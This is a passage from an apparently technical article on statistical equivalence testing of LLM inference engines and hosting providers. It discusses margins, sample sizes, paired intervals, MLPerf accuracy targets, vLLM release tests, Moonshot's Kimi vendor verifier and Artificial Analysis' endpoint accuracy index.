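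Tests can also be too sensitive for this purpose. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) compares the average log probabilities that a service reports for a single output token. This method can detect one step of additional training, at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. But a different GPU or a new compiler setting can also change the output, as *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) notes, so a detected difference doesn't prove that anyone changed the model.

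All these tests start from the hypothesis that two distributions are equal, or that one of several acceptable distributions is the right one. Two engines almost certainly produce slightly different distributions because they round differently. With a large enough sample, a test would detect even a harmless difference. It can also miss a serious difference if the sample is too small. Evaluators usually need to know whether the difference is small enough to ignore.

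### Setting the margin first

In an equivalence test, the evaluator chooses a margin before seeing the results. The margin is the largest difference in score that wouldn't matter, such as one percentage point. The usual method is to run two one-sided tests, one to show that the new engine's score is not lower by more than the margin, and the other to show that it is not higher by more than the margin. With a 5% error rate for each test, both succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin.

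An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. If the evaluation is small or noisy, the confidence interval is wide and the engines fail the test, whereas the same evaluation makes it easy to find "no significant difference" in an ordinary significance test.

When both engines answer the same items, let b be the share that went from right to wrong and c the share that went from wrong to right. For N items, the 90% interval is approximately

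(c − b) ± 1.645 × √((b + c − (b − c)²) / N).

Suppose 1.5% of items turn wrong and 1.4% turn right, roughly as in Verma's prefix-caching test with Qwen3-8B. The table applies these rates to a benchmark the size of GSM8K and one the size of GPQA:

| | 1,319 items | 198 items |
|---|---|---|
| Right to wrong | About 20 | About 3 |
| Wrong to right | About 18 | About 3 |
| 90% interval, in points | −0.1 ± 0.8 | −0.1 ± 2.0 |
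| Significant difference? | No | No |
| Equivalent within one point? | Yes | No |

The larger benchmark shows that the scores agree to within one point. The smaller one can't show this, even though the rates are the same, because its result is consistent with a loss of two points. With only about six changed answers, the formula is also a rough approximation.

Pairing the items makes a large difference. If accuracy is 93% and the evaluator treats the two runs as separate samples of 1,319 questions, the interval is ± 1.6 points, and the engines fail the test they pass in the table.

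A difference can also be significant and still lie within the margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, tested whether models do equally well in both languages. On 900 paired items, four models' scores differed significantly between the languages, by up to 4.8 points, but each model's two scores were equivalent within the chosen margin of ten points. That margin may suit a comparison of languages, but it is too wide for comparing engines, because most gaps between them would fall within it.

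### How many items a test needs

Two equally good engines can fail an equivalence test by chance. With 1,319 items, a one-point margin and the rates above, they would pass only about 37% of the time. The interval extends 0.8 points on each side of the measured difference, so that difference has to be within about 0.2 points of zero for them to pass. With a two-point margin, they would pass about 99% of the time.

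To plan the size of a test, Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, uses

N = (1.645 + 0.842)² × r / m²,

where r is the share of items whose correctness changes and m is the margin. For r = 2.9% and a margin of one point, this gives about 1,800 items. Singh describes this as the number needed for an 80% chance of passing when the true difference is zero. But the formula covers only one of the two ways to fail, and the measured difference can be too high as well as too low. The actual chance is about 60%. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 corrects this and gives about 2,480 items.

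The number of items required depends on how many answers change, not on how hard the questions are. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. In a typical comparison, answers changed on 14.0% of MMLU items but only 4.8% of items on GPQA, which is harder. With a two-point margin, his formula gives 2,164 items for MMLU and 749 for GPQA, or about 3,000 and 1,040 with the correction. If the true difference is not zero, more items are needed.

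Developers of compressed models rarely run such tests. Singh examined 16 claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none stated a margin in advance. In about 70% to 78% of his comparisons, depending on the data source, the results showed neither a significant difference nor equivalence within two points.

Tests with sampled replies need repeated runs because correctness varies by chance even on one engine. If a model has an 80% chance of solving an item, two independent runs disagree on it 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. For 1,319 such items, one run per engine gives an interval of ± 2.6 points for the difference in accuracy. Averaging 16 runs per engine reduces it to ± 0.6. The evaluator should calculate the interval from the differences between each item's averages on the two engines. Treating the 16 replies to a question as 16 separate questions would overstate the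 evidence about questions outside the benchmark.

### vLLM against transformers on 25,282 questions

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on six benchmarks with 25,282 questions in total. Their baseline was vLLM on eight H100 GPUs. Before testing compressed models, they made four changes that should not affect quality:

| Change from the baseline | Items whose correctness changed | Change in accuracy, in points |
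|---|---|---|
| Same command again | 1.31% | +0.02 |
| transformers instead of vLLM | 2.76% | +0.08 |
| One GPU instead of eight | 2.40% | +0.01 |
| A100 GPUs instead of H100s | 2.73% | +0.14 |

Changing the engine affected about as many answers as changing the GPU, and nearly half as many changed when the researchers repeated the run. For the switch to transformers, the 90% interval runs from about −0.1 to +0.25 points, so the engines would have passed an equivalence test with a margin of half a point. Kübler and colleagues did not set such a margin because they wanted to detect losses.

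For that they use a one-sided McNemar's test, which looks only at the changed items. If neither version is better, each changed item is equally likely to be lost or gained, like a coin toss. With 20 items lost and 18 gained, the test calculates the chance of at least 20 heads in 38 tosses, which is 44%, so there is no evidence of a loss.

The method exposed what was probably a bug in an engine. A 4-bit version of Llama 3.3 70B scored 17.7% on vLLM, while the original scored 57.15%. The drop was much smaller when the researchers ran the same 4-bit model on transformers.

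### Changes that an average conceals

In 145 of Singh's 1,707 comparisons, the two models had exactly equal accuracy, but in 128 of those 145 they got different items right. In the most extreme case, a test with 198 items, 34 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right, which is about a third of the test.

An equivalence test doesn't solve this, because it bounds only the average. In the worked example with 1,319 items, about 20 answers changed from right to wrong. The affected questions could be a random selection of borderline ones, or all the ones that contain a table, if the new engine drops line breaks. The interval is the same in both cases. To tell them apart, someone has to read those questions or compare groups of questions chosen in advance.

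Combining several benchmarks can hide a loss in the same way. Kübler and colleagues therefore use one test that pools all items and another based on the benchmark with the clearest drop. For a version of the 8B model with 8-bit weights, the pooled loss was 0.11 points and not significant (p = 0.21). The second test gave p = 0.014, which suggests a loss on at least one benchmark.

Rare failures are even harder to compare. If an engine produces no dangerous replies in 1,000 independent attempts, its true rate of dangerous replies could still be about 0.3%, the upper limit of a 95% interval. Two engines could therefore both pass this test and still fail at different rates.

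### MLPerf's accuracy targets

MLPerf Inference is an industry benchmark for the speed of AI hardware and software. Because a company could gain speed by making the model worse, the organisers also require a minimum accuracy. MLCommons (2026) set these targets for gpt-oss-120b in version 6.0:

| Test | Runs per question | Minimum accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 8 | 82.92% |
| GPQA Diamond | 5 | 74.95% |
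| LiveCodeBench v6 | 3 | 84.68% |

The five runs of GPQA's 198 questions produce 990 replies. If each reply had an independent 75% chance of being correct, the score would have a standard deviation of 1.4 points. An engine whose true accuracy equals the target would therefore pass or fail roughly by chance. MLCommons ran the evaluation several times to find reliable targets, but a target works well only if it is below the reference's average score by more than the noise.

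The rule also has no upper limit, so one submission could score 75% on GPQA and another 80%, and both would pass. MLPerf thus certifies that each engine is accurate enough, but not that the two are equivalent.

This benchmark uses different questions for its speed and accuracy runs, so a company could in principle use a fast setup for the speed run and an accurate one for the accuracy run. MLCommons added two checks to prevent this. One measures GPQA accuracy in the mode used for the speed test. The other requires the average reply in the speed test to be within 10% of the reference's length, which would expose an engine that saves time by stopping early.

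Targets for older models are relative to the model's quality in float32. For Llama 2 70B in version 5.1, *Benchmark Suite Results* lists two targets, 99% and 99.9%. The measure is ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a reply shares with an example answer. The float32 score on one version of ROUGE is 44.43, so the targets allow drops of 0.44 and 0.04. Replies must also exceed 90% of the reference's length.

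### vLLM's tests before each release

vLLM's developers publish a new version about every two weeks, and in June 2026 they merged 1,918 changes. Luu's *Keeping vLLM Production Quality* describes how they test these versions. Until May 2026, they had no system for running large models from end to end before a release. Version 0.20.0 reached users with two faults. One broke gpt-oss when it was split across several NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs, and the other made DeepSeek V4 much slower on another system.

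The developers now test 17 combinations of model and hardware every night and for every candidate version. The models include gpt-oss, DeepSeek V4 and Qwen3.5, and the hardware comes from NVIDIA and AMD. For each combination, they run a speed test, maths and reasoning benchmarks such as GSM8K, GPQA and AIME, and a test of tool calls. They release a candidate only if it passes the accuracy and speed tests and the full set of software tests.

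Luu gives no numerical limit for the loss of accuracy that would block a release. The tests compare vLLM with earlier versions of itself, not with other engines. But the developers save every question, reply, extracted answer and result, so they could do a paired equivalence test between any two versions without running the model again.

### Moonshot's verifier for Kimi models

Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi models, and many providers host them. It checks these providers by comparing their tool calls with those of its own service. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, an adaptation of this test, sends a provider 2,000 conversations, half of the original set. For each conversation, it compares whether the provider's model called a tool with whether Moonshot's did. It also checks that the calls have the required format.

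The measure of agreement is the F1 score. If Moonshot's model calls a tool in A conversations, the provider's in B, and both in C, then

F1 = 2C / (A + B).

Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sets the minimum at 73% for the Kimi K2 Thinking model. In the November 2025 results, Moonshot's own model called a tool in 1,958 conversations. A provider with the same number of calls could pass if only about 1,430 of them were in the same conversations as Moonshot's. Some disagreement is expected because the test uses a temperature of 1.0, so even Moonshot's service wouldn't make the same decisions twice. Comparing only the totals would be more lenient, because it would give this provider a perfect match.

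vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how a vLLM user ran the verifier to debug Kimi K2's tool calls. Part of the fix was a newer chat template. Comparing token IDs could have shown directly that the prompts differed.

The company has since extended the verifier. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, published with the K2.6 model, explains that many reports of unusual scores came from wrong sampling settings. The new version therefore runs benchmarks only after a provider passes every check that it enforces the right settings. The benchmarks cover images, tool calls, programming and long replies. Short tests can miss faults in the KV cache, so one benchmark consists of AIME 2025 problems with up to 98,304 tokens per reply. Moonshot's service scores 98.4% on it, averaged over 32 runs. The full procedure takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. The post lists the official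 scores but gives no limit on how far a provider's scores may differ from them.

### Companies that host gpt-oss

In August 2025, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis compared companies that host gpt-oss-120b by running the AIME 2025 benchmark 32 times on each service, and found surprisingly large differences (Willison, 2025, *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*).

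The firm now publishes an Endpoint Accuracy Index, which compares each service with a copy of the model on its own servers. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* gives three tests equal weight:

| Test | Questions | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 500 | 3 |
| Difficult academic questions | 250 | 10 |
| Questions about long documents | 25 | 25 |

Each service gets a score as a percentage of the reference, with a 95% confidence interval. The firm calls a service "within range" if the interval includes 100%. This is a significance test without a margin, so a noisier measurement makes a service more likely to pass. A service at 90% ± 12 would be within range and one at 98% ± 1 would not, even though the first could be as much as 22 points below the reference and the second only about three.

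The interval also reflects only the variation between runs. Running the same 25 questions about long documents 25 times gives a precise score for those questions, but it doesn't show how the service would do on other questions.

In autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* listed 15 providers with scores from 78% (Google Vertex) to 104% (Amazon Bedrock). The next lowest were Together AI at 81% and Groq at 90%. Ten providers were within four points of the reference. Services can change, though, and according to the blogger Durner, an early comparison had put Bedrock 6.3 points behind the leading provider on GPQA.

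Averaging three tests can hide a failure in one of them. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the index in August, some gpt-oss services scored 22% on tool calls, which is 59% of the reference score of 37%. If such a service matched the reference on the other two tests, its index would still be 86%.

The firm mostly names causes other than rounding. Providers read and format tool calls differently, cut off long documents or limit the length of replies. Some services also produced far fewer reasoning tokens at the same reasoning setting. For two of the first three models in the index, the lowest-scoring services wrote only about half as many tokens as the reference, which an evaluator can see without scoring any answers.
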